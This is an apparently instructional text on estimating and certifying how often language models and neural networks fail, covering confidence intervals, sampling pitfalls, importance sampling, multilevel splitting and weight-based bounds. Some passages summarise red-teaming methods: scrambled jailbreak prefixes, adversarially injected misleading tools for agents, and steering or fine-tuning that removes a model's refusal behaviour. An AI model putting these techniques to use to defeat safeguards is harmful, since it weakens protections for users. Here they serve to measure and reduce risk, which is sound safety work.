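Isha Chaudhary, Gagandeep Singh and their colleagues have applied the Clopper-Pearson method to language models in a series of studies. In their bias study, they call the method LLMCert-B and apply it to nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. The four closed models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each interval used 50 samples, and the intervals covered two datasets, one with 250 pairs of prompts about gender and occupations and the other with 48 pairs about racial stereotypes.

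The table gives the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a biased pair of responses. Chaudhary and colleagues report the probability of an unbiased pair, so these figures are one minus theirs.

| Model | Random tokens, larger dataset | Scrambled jailbreaks, larger dataset | Scrambled jailbreaks, smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 to 0.08 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 0.01 to 0.15 |
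| GPT-3.5 | 0 to 0.08 | 0.33 to 0.56 | 0.12 to 0.34 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0 to 0.08 | 0.17 to 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 0 to 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 to 0.07 | 0 to 0.08 | 0 to 0.07 |

The intervals show differences that tests with a fixed set of prompts had missed. GPT-4 gave unbiased responses 99.8 percent of the time on the larger dataset without a prefix, and 99.9 percent of the time with the main jailbreak in its original form. Its bias appeared only with the scrambled versions of the jailbreak. Chaudhary and colleagues switched off Gemini's safety filters to test the model itself, so the Gemini row does not describe the product customers received.

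An interval of 0 to 0.07 is the best possible result with 50 samples, since even a model with p = 0 would receive it. Chaudhary and colleagues justify the choice of 50 with an experiment on Mistral, in which the average bounds changed little when they drew more samples. That argument doesn't apply to models that rarely fail, because with 200 samples and no violations, the upper bound would fall from 0.07 to 0.018.

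The averages in the table also understate how precisely the samples can estimate the average probability over the whole dataset. Each interval is wide because it uses only 50 samples for one pair of prompts. The 250 pairs have 12,500 samples in total. If these are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives the dataset average to within 0.012 at 95% confidence. This pooled estimate is suitable for comparing two models overall, but not for judging a particular prompt, which requires that prompt's own interval.

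Chaudhary and colleagues used the same method for the driving tests in *Lumos*. The models decode greedily, so all the randomness comes from the scenes. Qwen2-VL, which failed the right-turn test at least 90 percent of the time in heavy rain, failed it with probability 0.12 to 0.22 in clear weather. When asked whether the car needs to stop, both Qwen2-VL and the other model, Llava, did better in rain. Llava's probability of a wrong answer was 0.70 to 0.81 in clear weather and 0.29 to 0.42 in rain.

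A reader can check such intervals by recomputing them. *Lumos* reports a sample size of 200 for these tests, but two details suggest that some used 250. The reported accuracy for right turns in clear weather is 83.2 percent, which is 208 out of 250 but not a whole number out of 200. The right-turn and braking intervals are also as narrow as 250 samples would make them. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

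A single sample can be a whole conversation rather than one response. *Lumos* also describes a study by Wang and colleagues (2025) that bounds the risk of harmful answers in conversations. They link questions with similar meanings in a graph and follow a random path through it, asking one question per turn. A conversation counts as a violation if any of its answers is harmful.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) studies AI agents that choose software tools from a public registry. A search program picks ten candidates from a pool of about 300 tools, and a language model selects one. Each trial runs for ten rounds. Another language model adds five misleading tools to the pool, then replaces them between rounds based on the agent's selection. A trial succeeds only if the agent picks a suitable tool in every round.

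With 1,000 trials, Yeon and colleagues found that the 95% upper bound on an agent's probability of success was about 0.20 for two kinds of misleading tools. Four open models with 4 to 14 billion weights all did about this badly. Without added tools, the lower bounds on their success rates were between 0.69 and 0.75. Yeon and colleagues use an upper bound because they want to show that the agents fail. Showing that an agent is reliable would require a lower bound.

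The comparison exaggerates the effect of the misleading tools, because the figures without them are for a single selection. An agent that chose correctly 85 percent of the time, independently in each round, would succeed in all ten rounds only 20 percent of the time. It is fairer to use the single-round result. For Llama 3.1 8B, the upper bound on success after one round was 0.50 with the more effective kind of tool, still well below the results without added tools.

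### Stopping when the result looks good

The formulas assume that the analyst fixed n without regard to the results. Suppose the chatbot has p = 0.02 exactly and should therefore fail the bank's requirement. In a test of 149 responses, it produces no violations and passes 4.9 percent of the time. An analyst who sees one violation might continue to 236 responses, where one violation is allowed. If she sees a second, she might continue to 313, where two are allowed. Each test is valid at 95% confidence on its own, but the chance of passing at least one of them is 9.3 percent. If she keeps adding such tests without limit, the chatbot is certain to pass eventually.

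Signs of this mistake include an unusual sample size that nobody justified in advance and a bound that barely meets the requirement. One remedy is to plan how many times to test the data and divide the permitted error among those tests. PROVERO does this by computing the largest number of comparisons it could make and giving each an equal share of δ. The impatient analyst could give each of her three tests an error rate of 1.67 percent, and the first would then require 203 responses without a violation instead of 149.

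A *confidence sequence* allows any number of looks. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and the chance that any of them ever misses p is at most α. One standard construction gives the following 95% upper bound after n samples without a violation:

p_U = 1 − (0.05 / (n + 1))^(1/n).

The analyst can compute this bound after every response and stop whenever she likes, but at any given n it is weaker than the bound for a sample size fixed in advance. She needs 451 responses without a violation to show that p is below 0.02, about three times as many as with a fixed sample size. After 3,000 such responses the bound is 0.0037, compared with 0.001.

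### Several responses to the same prompt

An analyst who wants to bound p over a population of prompts may write 30 prompts and sample ten responses to each. The 300 responses are not independent, because responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose one prompt in 20 always causes a violation and the others never do, so p is 0.05. The 30 prompts include none of the bad ones 21 percent of the time. The analyst then sees 300 good responses and claims with 95% confidence that p is below 0.01, when it is five times that. Her bound is therefore wrong 21 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Counting the 30 prompts as the sample gives the correct bound, 0.095.

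This mistake is easy to spot if a paper reports the number of prompts, because n should not exceed that number. The best remedy is to draw a new prompt for every response. If the analyst already has several responses per prompt, she can treat the share of violations for each prompt as one value between 0 and 1 and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 30 values. Repeated responses are a problem only if the prompt is also random. If the claim is about one fixed prompt, she should draw repeated responses to it.

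The studies on agents correctly count only independent runs as samples. Yeon and colleagues make 10,000 selections in 1,000 trials of ten rounds, but they count each trial once and start every trial with a new request and new tools. *CORE-RL* likewise counts whole episodes and draws a new starting state and new noise for each. Baluta and colleagues also state that the network must not carry information from one sample to the next. A chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations would break this condition, so the analyst has to reset it before each case.

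### Reporting the best of many results

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of the chatbot, all with p = 0.02, on 149 responses each. Each version has a 4.9 percent chance of producing no violations, so there is a 64 percent chance that at least one version produces none. If the developer publishes only that version's result, the public sees a 95 percent bound that looks valid but is probably due to luck.

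The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of results. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) uses it with Clopper-Pearson bounds when an analyst has to choose among several candidate decision rules. With 20 versions, each bound has an error rate of 0.25 percent, and all 20 are correct together with at least 95% confidence, so the bound is valid for whichever version the developer picks. When n samples contain no violations, the correction only raises the upper bound from about 3/n to about 6/n, which doubling the number of samples offsets.

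The correction also applies when all the results are reported. In the bias study, a reader who wants 95% confidence in all 250 intervals at once would need each interval to have 99.98% confidence. The interval for a sample with no violations would then run from 0 to 0.17 instead of 0 to 0.07.

Another remedy is to choose the best version with one sample and bound its p with a new sample. This bound needs no correction because the new sample wasn't used to choose the version. In either case, the developer should disclose how many versions and properties the tests covered, since readers can't tell from a single published bound.

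### Changing the prompts after seeing the results

Suppose an analyst finds six violations in 300 responses, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.039. If she then discards three of the six prompts as unrealistic, the bound falls to 0.026. But she did not check the other 294 prompts in the same way, so the remaining sample is no longer a random draw from any distribution she could specify.

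To avoid this, she can write down a rule before the test for excluding prompts and have someone apply it without seeing the responses. If the results persuade her that the distribution was wrong, she can change it and draw a new sample. If she publishes the sampling program and its random seed, others can check that no prompts are missing.

The same problem arises if a developer trains the model on the prompts it failed and then repeats the test on them. The model is no longer independent of the sample, so a perfect score on those 300 prompts is weak evidence about the rest of the distribution. Testing the retrained model requires new prompts.

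Prompts can, however, depend on earlier outputs within a single trial. In the study by Yeon and colleagues, the misleading tools in each round depend on the agent's previous selection, but this rule is part of the stated distribution and the same in all 1,000 trials. The bound is valid for that process, but a stronger method of generating misleading tools could produce a lower success rate.

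## Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Suppose a chatbot violates a property once in a million responses and produces 100 million responses a day. It then commits about 100 violations a day, but a test of 3,000 responses has a 99.7 percent chance of finding none. By the 3/n rule, a clean test of that size shows only that p is below 0.001, which would still allow up to 100,000 violations a day.

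Estimating p takes even more samples than ruling out a higher value. The relative error of the plain estimate, violations divided by samples, is about 1/√(np). Reducing this error to 10 percent takes about 100 violations, which here means sampling 100 million responses. Rare-event methods can need far fewer samples because they use more information than the detector's yes-or-no outputs. Most produce estimates, and only importance sampling comes with a simple guarantee.

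### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a different distribution, the *proposal*, in which violations are common, and then corrects for the change. Let P(r) be the probability of response r under the target model, the one the claim is about, and Q(r) its probability under the proposal. The analyst draws n responses from the proposal. She gives each violating response the weight P(r) / Q(r) and every other response the weight zero. Her estimate W is the average weight:

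W = (1/n) × Σ v(r) × P(r) / Q(r), summed over the n sampled responses,

where v(r) is 1 if r violates the property and 0 if it does not. The expected value of a single weight is

Σ Q(r) × v(r) × P(r) / Q(r) = Σ v(r) × P(r) = p, summed over all possible responses.

Q cancels, so W is *unbiased*, meaning its expected value is exactly p. This holds only if the proposal can produce every violating response that the target model can.

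For example, suppose only two responses, A and B, violate the property, and p is one in a million.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the target model | 0.0000001 | 0.0000009 |
| Probability under a good proposal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight with the good proposal | 0.0000002 | 0.0000018 |
| Probability under a poor proposal | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| Weight with the poor proposal | 0.0000002 | 0.09 |

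With the good proposal, half the draws have weight 0.0000002 and half have weight 0.0000018, so the average weight is 0.000001, which is p. A hundred draws estimate p with a standard error of 8 percent of its value. Plain sampling would need about 150 million responses for the same precision.

The ideal proposal would draw A 10 percent of the time and B 90 percent, in proportion to how often the target model produces them. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would be enough to find p. But building this proposal requires already knowing p.

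### How the answer can be far too small

The poor proposal is unbiased too, since 0.5 × 0.0000002 + 0.00001 × 0.09 is also 0.000001. But a sample of 1,000 draws has a 99 percent chance of containing no B. The estimate is then about 0.0000001, a tenth of the true value p, with an apparent standard error of only 3 percent. In the remaining 1 percent of samples, B appears and the estimate is about 90 times p or more. These errors cancel on average over many runs, but the estimate from any single run is far from p.

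A typical sample shows no sign of the problem. All the violations have the same weight, so checking whether the weights are stable won't reveal it, and a second run will probably give a similar result.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples a given proposal needs. The answer depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which measures how far the proposal is from the ideal one:

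D = Σ (P(r) / p) × ln(P(r) / (p × Q(r))), summed over all violating responses.

About e^D samples are necessary and sufficient. e^D is 1.4 for the good proposal and about 24,000 for the poor one, though the second figure is only a rough guide because B appears once in 100,000 draws. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives the exact inequalities. They imply that with far fewer than e^D samples, the estimate almost always falls below p, provided the logarithms of the weights stay close to their average. D depends on all the violating responses, including those the analyst hasn't found.

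Long responses make a good proposal harder to build. The weight of a response is the product of one probability ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the target model gives each token a probability 5 percent higher than the proposal does, the weight of a 200-token response is about 17,000 times what it would be if the two agreed.

### The guarantee that survives

One guarantee holds even for a poor proposal. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative can reach k times its average at most 1/k of the time. W is never negative and its average is p, so for any d between 0 and 1

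P(W ≥ p / d) ≤ d.

Therefore, p is at least d × W with confidence 1 − d. At 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and the lower bound is W / 20. In the typical sample from the poor proposal, W is 0.0000001 and the bound is 0.000000005, which is true but 200 times lower than p. In the 1% of samples that contain B, the bound is above p and therefore false, but this is within the 5% error rate allowed at 95% confidence.

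The factor of 20 is large, but repeating the estimate independently can reduce it. The chance that five independent runs all give estimates of at least c × p is at most 1/c^5. Setting this limit to 0.05 gives a c of about 1.8, so p is at least 0.55 times the smallest of the five estimates, with 95% confidence. The analyst has to choose the number of runs and the proposal before drawing the samples for the bound, and has to calculate P(r) with the decoding settings named in the claim.

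An upper bound is much harder, because it needs a limit on the weight of every violating response, known or unknown. Suppose these weights are at most M, so that P(r) is at most M × Q(r) for every violating response r. The proposal then produces a violation with probability at least p / M. If n draws contain no violations, the 3/n rule limits p / M to about 3/n, and therefore p to about 3M/n. If violations appear, the analyst can divide the weights by M, which puts them between 0 and 1, and apply Hoeffding's inequality.

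To show that p is below one in a million with 3,000 draws that contain no violations, M has to be at most 0.001, so the analyst must prove that the proposal makes every possible violation at least 1,000 times more likely. There is no obvious way to prove this for a language model. The analyst can cap the weights at 1/s by drawing a share s of the responses from the target model, but 1/s is at least 1, so the upper bound is no better than the one from plain sampling. Importance sampling can therefore show that a model's failure rate is at least some value, but can rarely show that the model is safe.

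### Sampling from less safe versions of a model

For language models, a convenient proposal is an altered copy of the target model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a safety-trained model less safe by *activation steering*, which changes the network's internal activations as it runs. They find a direction associated with refusing by comparing the average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Removing part of this direction from the activations makes the model refuse less often.

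Stronger steering produces more harmful responses, but also more responses that the target model would hardly ever generate. To keep the proposal close to the target, Angell and colleagues blend the two models' probabilities at each token and, after a certain number of tokens, generate the rest of the response with the target model alone. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point on a tenth of the prompts, then use the same settings for all the prompts. Blending limits the weights, but the limit is too high to be useful. If half of each token's probability comes from the target model, a response of 100 tokens can still have a weight of up to 2^100.

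The main test used 313 harmful questions from a public benchmark, without jailbreaks, and five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. For each question, Angell and colleagues compared an estimate from 1,000 steered responses with the share of harmful responses among 10,000 plain ones. The two generally agreed, with error measured as the average log-ratio between them. They report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 are enough for probabilities around 0.0001. At that probability, 500 plain responses would include no harmful ones 95 percent of the time.

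This comparison provides little evidence about the rarest failures. It leaves out every question for which the 10,000 plain responses contained no violation, and even a plain estimate of 0.001 has a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10^−12. Ten thousand plain responses are too few to distinguish this from 10^−6, and a proposal that missed the most likely kind of harmful answer would produce the same figure.

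The estimate depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Grok-3 rephrased it 25 times, the estimate for the most harmful version was 0.0015, about 300 million times higher than for the original. Plain sampling supports the general pattern. On a subset of 100 questions, with 100 attempts at each version, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original questions and to 61 percent of their worst rewordings.

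Some of the rare violations may be false alarms by the detector, a small language model. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the questions under greedy decoding, but 74 percent of the questions drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. If the detector wrongly flagged an average of one acceptable answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the questions even if Llama never gave a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such detectors make mistakes but do not correct the estimates for them.

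The method requires white-box access because it uses steering. Angell and colleagues report estimates without confidence bounds. These estimates are unbiased before any correction for the detector, so an analyst could divide each by 20 to get a lower confidence bound.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead of its activations. They point out that the steering method needs examples of the violation to build and tune the proposal, and that these are hard to get when the violation is very rare. They need no examples because they train the altered model on a smooth score that rises as a violation becomes more likely. They also penalize the altered model for drifting too far from the target, and adjust the penalty during training according to how stable the weights are.

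The experiments covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities could be established independently. They used GPT-2 Small (about 120 million weights) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 samples from the altered GPT-2 gave a 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, averaged over the events. This means about one run in 20 was wrong by more than a factor of 16. In the most easily checked group of events, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including training. The method needs white-box access and produces estimates.

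Yang and colleagues also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which searches for rare responses by making a long series of small changes to a text. The method found no events with probabilities below about 0.00001. Yang and colleagues think this is because small changes rarely lead from one isolated group of violating responses to another.

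### Rare prompts and activation extrapolation

Importance sampling also works when the prompt is random and decoding is greedy. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compare importance sampling with *activation extrapolation*, which does not require finding a violation.

The experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random prompts, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. A violation occurred when the model's most likely next token was a chosen target token. The true probabilities came from running each model on 2^32 prompts, or about 4.3 billion, from each distribution. The experiments then tested up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use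 about 65,000 prompts. The true values are uncertain at the low end, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

The four methods work as follows:

- Token-gradient importance sampling calculates how much each possible token, in each position of the prompt, raises the target's score. It makes the helpful tokens more common and draws each position independently.
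- Metropolis-Hastings importance sampling takes a random walk through the space of prompts. It changes one token at a time and favours prompts with a high score for the target, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together.
- Quadratic logit decomposition records the last activations before the output for 65,000 random prompts and splits each record into two parts. It assumes that the parts are independent and pairs every first part with every second part. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share that would yield the target token.
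- Gaussian logit difference records the gap between the target's score and the highest score, fits a bell curve to the gaps, and reads off the probability that the gap closes.

The first two methods use importance sampling, and the last two use activation extrapolation. The table shows the typical factor by which the estimates were off, calculated from the average squared error in the logarithm of the probability. The baseline uses the same best-fitting guess for every token, which is the best plain sampling could do with this compute budget.

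| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 13 | 14 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 11 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7 | 9 |
| Token-gradient importance sampling | 4 | 7 |
| Metropolis-Hastings importance sampling | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling had the lowest error. Wu and Hilton mainly used another measure of error, the Itakura-Saito loss, which penalises underestimates more heavily, and the methods rank in the same order under it. They suggest that the token-gradient method falls behind on larger models because combinations of tokens matter more in those models.

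These errors are smaller than an analyst could expect in practice. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens in the same distribution. An analyst trying to estimate an unknown p would not have those probabilities. The formula also replaces estimates of zero, which several methods often produced, with a small positive number.

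All four methods need white-box access to either gradients or activations, and all produce estimates. The unadjusted output of the token-gradient method is unbiased, so the lower bound from Markov's inequality applies to it. The Metropolis-Hastings version estimates one of its constants from the same random walk, so it is not exactly unbiased and the bound does not strictly apply.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails when violating inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose output looks random. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. The weakness of quadratic logit decomposition is its assumption of independence. With a larger budget, it improved for a while and then levelled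 off, still behind importance sampling. ARC has since pursued estimates of this kind for wide random networks.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It dates from work on particle physics around 1950, and *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks. It requires a number that measures how close an output is to a violation and is zero or more when the violation has occurred. For an image classifier, this number can be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class.

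The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw N inputs at random from the stated distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the inputs reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the surviving inputs at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. The copies spread out over the region above the level.
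5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the shares of inputs that reached each level.

If the algorithm sets five levels and 20 percent of the final group are violations, the estimate is 0.1^5 × 0.2, or two in a million. Each share is large enough to estimate from a modest sample, even though the product is tiny.

If p is zero, the level might never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the algorithm once the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report p as zero.

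One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, along with 500 properties that exact methods had already settled. Splitting found violations of all 172 properties that had any, and reported a probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs per property missed eight of the 172. A splitting run took about 3 seconds and a plain run about 3 minutes. The two methods' estimates agreed closely where violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure. They also agreed on an image classifier with about 2 million weights.

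Splitting saves more runs over plain sampling when violations are rarer. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per level, so each level takes 10 million runs of the network. When p is one in a million, five rounds of moves take 50 million runs, and plain sampling with that many runs would find about 50 violations. When p is one in a trillion, splitting takes about twice as many runs as before, while plain sampling needs a million times as many to find the same number of violations.

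The method doesn't need gradients or weights, but it does need a graded score, not just a yes-or-no detector. The score also has to rise as inputs get closer to a violation. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a certain password, a prompt with most of the password may score no higher than any other, in which case the levels don't guide the search toward the password. The copies can also gather around one kind of violation and miss another.

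In both cases the estimate is too low, as with a poor proposal. Splitting is unbiased if the moves in step 4 sample perfectly from the region above the level, but a finite number of moves does not achieve this. The lower bound from Markov's inequality is therefore not guaranteed. Any violation the algorithm finds proves that violations exist, but an estimate of zero does not show that they are absent or rare.

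*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies splitting to language models with text-only access, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Small random steps are difficult to take in text, so the method takes them in a numerical space and uses the vocabulary of a separate open model to turn each point into a prompt. The score is the length of the response or, for the open models tested, how repetitive it is. These scores suit failures that waste computing resources. The method estimated the probability of extreme cases from as few as 200 responses.

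The prompts are strings of tokens that no user would type, and a different open model yields different prompts and probabilities. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### Extrapolating from the largest observed risks

A developer may want to know about the worst prompt among the millions that users will send, after testing only a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict this from the riskiest prompts in the test. For each prompt x they measure p(x), the chance that a response to it violates the property, and convert it to a score:

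ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that for high scores

ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n prompts, the highest score should be near the level that a share 1/n of prompts exceed, so the forecast is ψ = −(ln n + b) / a. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the forecast of ln(1/p(x)) for the worst prompt by the same factor. If the fitted line gives the worst prompt a probability of one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000, the factor is two thirds. The forecast probability is then about 0.002 for 10,000 prompts and 0.017 for 100,000.

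They tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before safety training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They also report that 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by an average factor of more than 3,000.

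They also forecast the chance of at least one violation when the model answers each of up to 500,000 prompts once. Forecasts made from 1,000 test prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

In these tests, a violation meant producing one particular harmful sentence, whose exact probability Jones and colleagues could calculate from the token probabilities. That probability understates the real risk, because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test with text-only access, they sampled 100 or 500 responses to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, but repeated sampling can measure p(x) only for prompts that fail fairly often. They suggest importance sampling as a more efficient way to measure it.

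The result is a forecast with no guaranteed error rate. It fell below the true value 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper bound may do so at most 5% of the time. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test contained and will not adapt to the model's answers. Even if both assumptions hold, the ten riskiest prompts may give no information about rarer failures. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the violation, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including no such prompt, and the line through the ten highest scores will not predict the violation.

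Angell and colleagues made a related forecast with their own estimates, using 30 percent of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst cases among the other 70 percent. The predictions were accurate, but the random split almost certainly put rewordings of the same question in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, which is easier than predicting the risk from new subjects.

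## Deterministic bounds computed from the weights

An analyst with white-box access can bound p without sampling. She divides the possible inputs into regions, proves for as many regions as she can that the network meets or violates the property throughout, and adds up the probabilities of those regions.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, which vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Its output is

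f = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1).

The function max(0, y), known as a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. It is one of the most common non-linear functions in neural networks. The property is that f is at most 0.5.

With only two inputs, we can calculate p directly as an area. The inputs fill a square of area 1, and the violations fill the corner triangle where x1 + x2 is above 1.5. The triangle has an area of 0.125, so p is 0.125 and the network meets the property with probability 0.875. Larger networks rarely have a violating region simple enough to draw.

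*Interval arithmetic* approaches the same numbers without geometry by replacing every number in the calculation with a range. To find the lower end of a weighted sum, it uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the upper end. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the range of its output. For example, if x1 and x2 are both between 0 and 0.5, then x1 + x2 − 1 is between −1 and 0, so f is zero and the network meets the property on that entire box.

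The analyst starts with four equal boxes and then splits the undecided ones.

| Round | x1 | x2 | Range of f | Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | meets | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | meets | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | meets | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | undecided | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | meets | 0.0625 |
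| 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | undecided | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | undecided | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | violates | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.25 to 0.5 | meets | 0.015625 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.875 to 1 | 0.375 to 0.625 | undecided | 0.015625 |
| 3 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.375 to 0.625 | undecided | 0.015625 |
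| 3 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.875 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 | violates | 0.015625 |

After the first round, the probability of meeting the property is between 0.75 and 1. The second round raises the lower bound and reduces the upper bound by 0.0625 each, to 0.8125 and 0.9375. The third round splits both undecided boxes. The table shows the pieces of one, and the pieces of the other are their mirror image. Two more boxes meet the property and two more violate it, so the bounds become 0.84375 and 0.90625.

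Neighbouring boxes share an edge, but an edge has no area and therefore no probability, so counting it twice does not change the result. The box where f runs from 0.5 to 1 counts as a violation because f equals 0.5 only at one corner, which also has no probability.

In general, the probability of meeting the property is at least the total probability of the boxes that meet it, and at most one minus the total probability of the boxes that violate it. For the violation probability this means

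Σ P(box), over boxes that violate ≤ p ≤ 1 − Σ P(box), over boxes that meet.

After three rounds, p is between 0.09375 and 0.15625, and the undecided mass is 0.0625. Each further round doubles the number of undecided boxes and halves their total probability. After nine rounds and 1,024 boxes, the undecided mass is below 0.001. A 95% confidence interval that narrow would require about 1.7 million samples. The deterministic method's advantage over sampling shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows.

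### Linear relaxation

In the example, the calculated range of f was exact on every box, so each undecided box contained both kinds of input. Only splitting can settle such a box. In most networks, interval arithmetic also leaves boxes undecided because its ranges are too wide. Suppose another layer computes g = x1 − f. Over the whole square, x1 and f both range from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic puts g between −1 and 1. But g can't be negative, because f is never larger than x1. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats x1 and f as independent, even though f depends on x1.

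*Linear relaxation* preserves part of this connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a widely used version called CROWN. For a ReLU whose incoming value y is between l and u, there are three cases:

- If l is zero or more, the ReLU returns y, so no approximation is necessary.
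- If u is zero or less, it returns 0, which is also exact.
- If l is negative and u is positive, its output is at most u(y − l)/(u − l), the straight line that joins its values at l and u. Its output is at least αy for any α between 0 and 1. CROWN normally uses 0 if l is at least as far from zero as u, and 1 otherwise.

In the example, y = x1 + x2 − 1 is between −1 and 1, so f is at most (y + 1)/2, which equals (x1 + x2)/2. Therefore

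g = x1 − f ≥ x1 − (x1 + x2)/2 = (x1 − x2)/2 ≥ −0.5.

The lower bound improves from −1 to −0.5 because half of x1 cancels. Splitting the square raises the bound to 0, the true minimum.

For a deep network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. At each layer it multiplies by the weights, then replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. When it reaches the inputs, the bound is a single linear function whose largest value on a box is easy to find. Other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, use different lines but the same procedure. CROWN also needs the bounds l and u for every neuron, which can come from interval arithmetic or from running CROWN on the earlier layers first.

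Splitting a box occasionally makes a CROWN bound worse. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a ReLU with an input between −3 and 2, for which CROWN's lower bound is 0. If the range shrinks to between −1 and 2, CROWN uses a different line and the lower bound falls to −1. Both bounds are valid, and a program can keep the better one, since a bound that holds on a box also holds on each part of it.

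All these coefficients are products of weights and slopes, so CROWN requires the weights. Outputs alone can't replace them when the inputs are continuous, because another network could agree on any finite set of tested inputs and behave differently in between. If there are finitely many inputs, the analyst can compute p exactly without the weights by running the network on all of them and adding up the probabilities of the violations. In a census benchmark by Boetius and colleagues, four variables allow 38,000 combinations, which a computer can easily enumerate, but eight allow 2.4 billion.

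### The PV algorithm

*Branch and bound* is the general name for splitting a problem into parts, bounding each part and splitting the undecided ones again. Boetius and colleagues use it in their program PV, which bounds the probability of a stated condition on the network's output:

1. Start with one box that contains every possible input. The bounds on the probability are 0 and 1.
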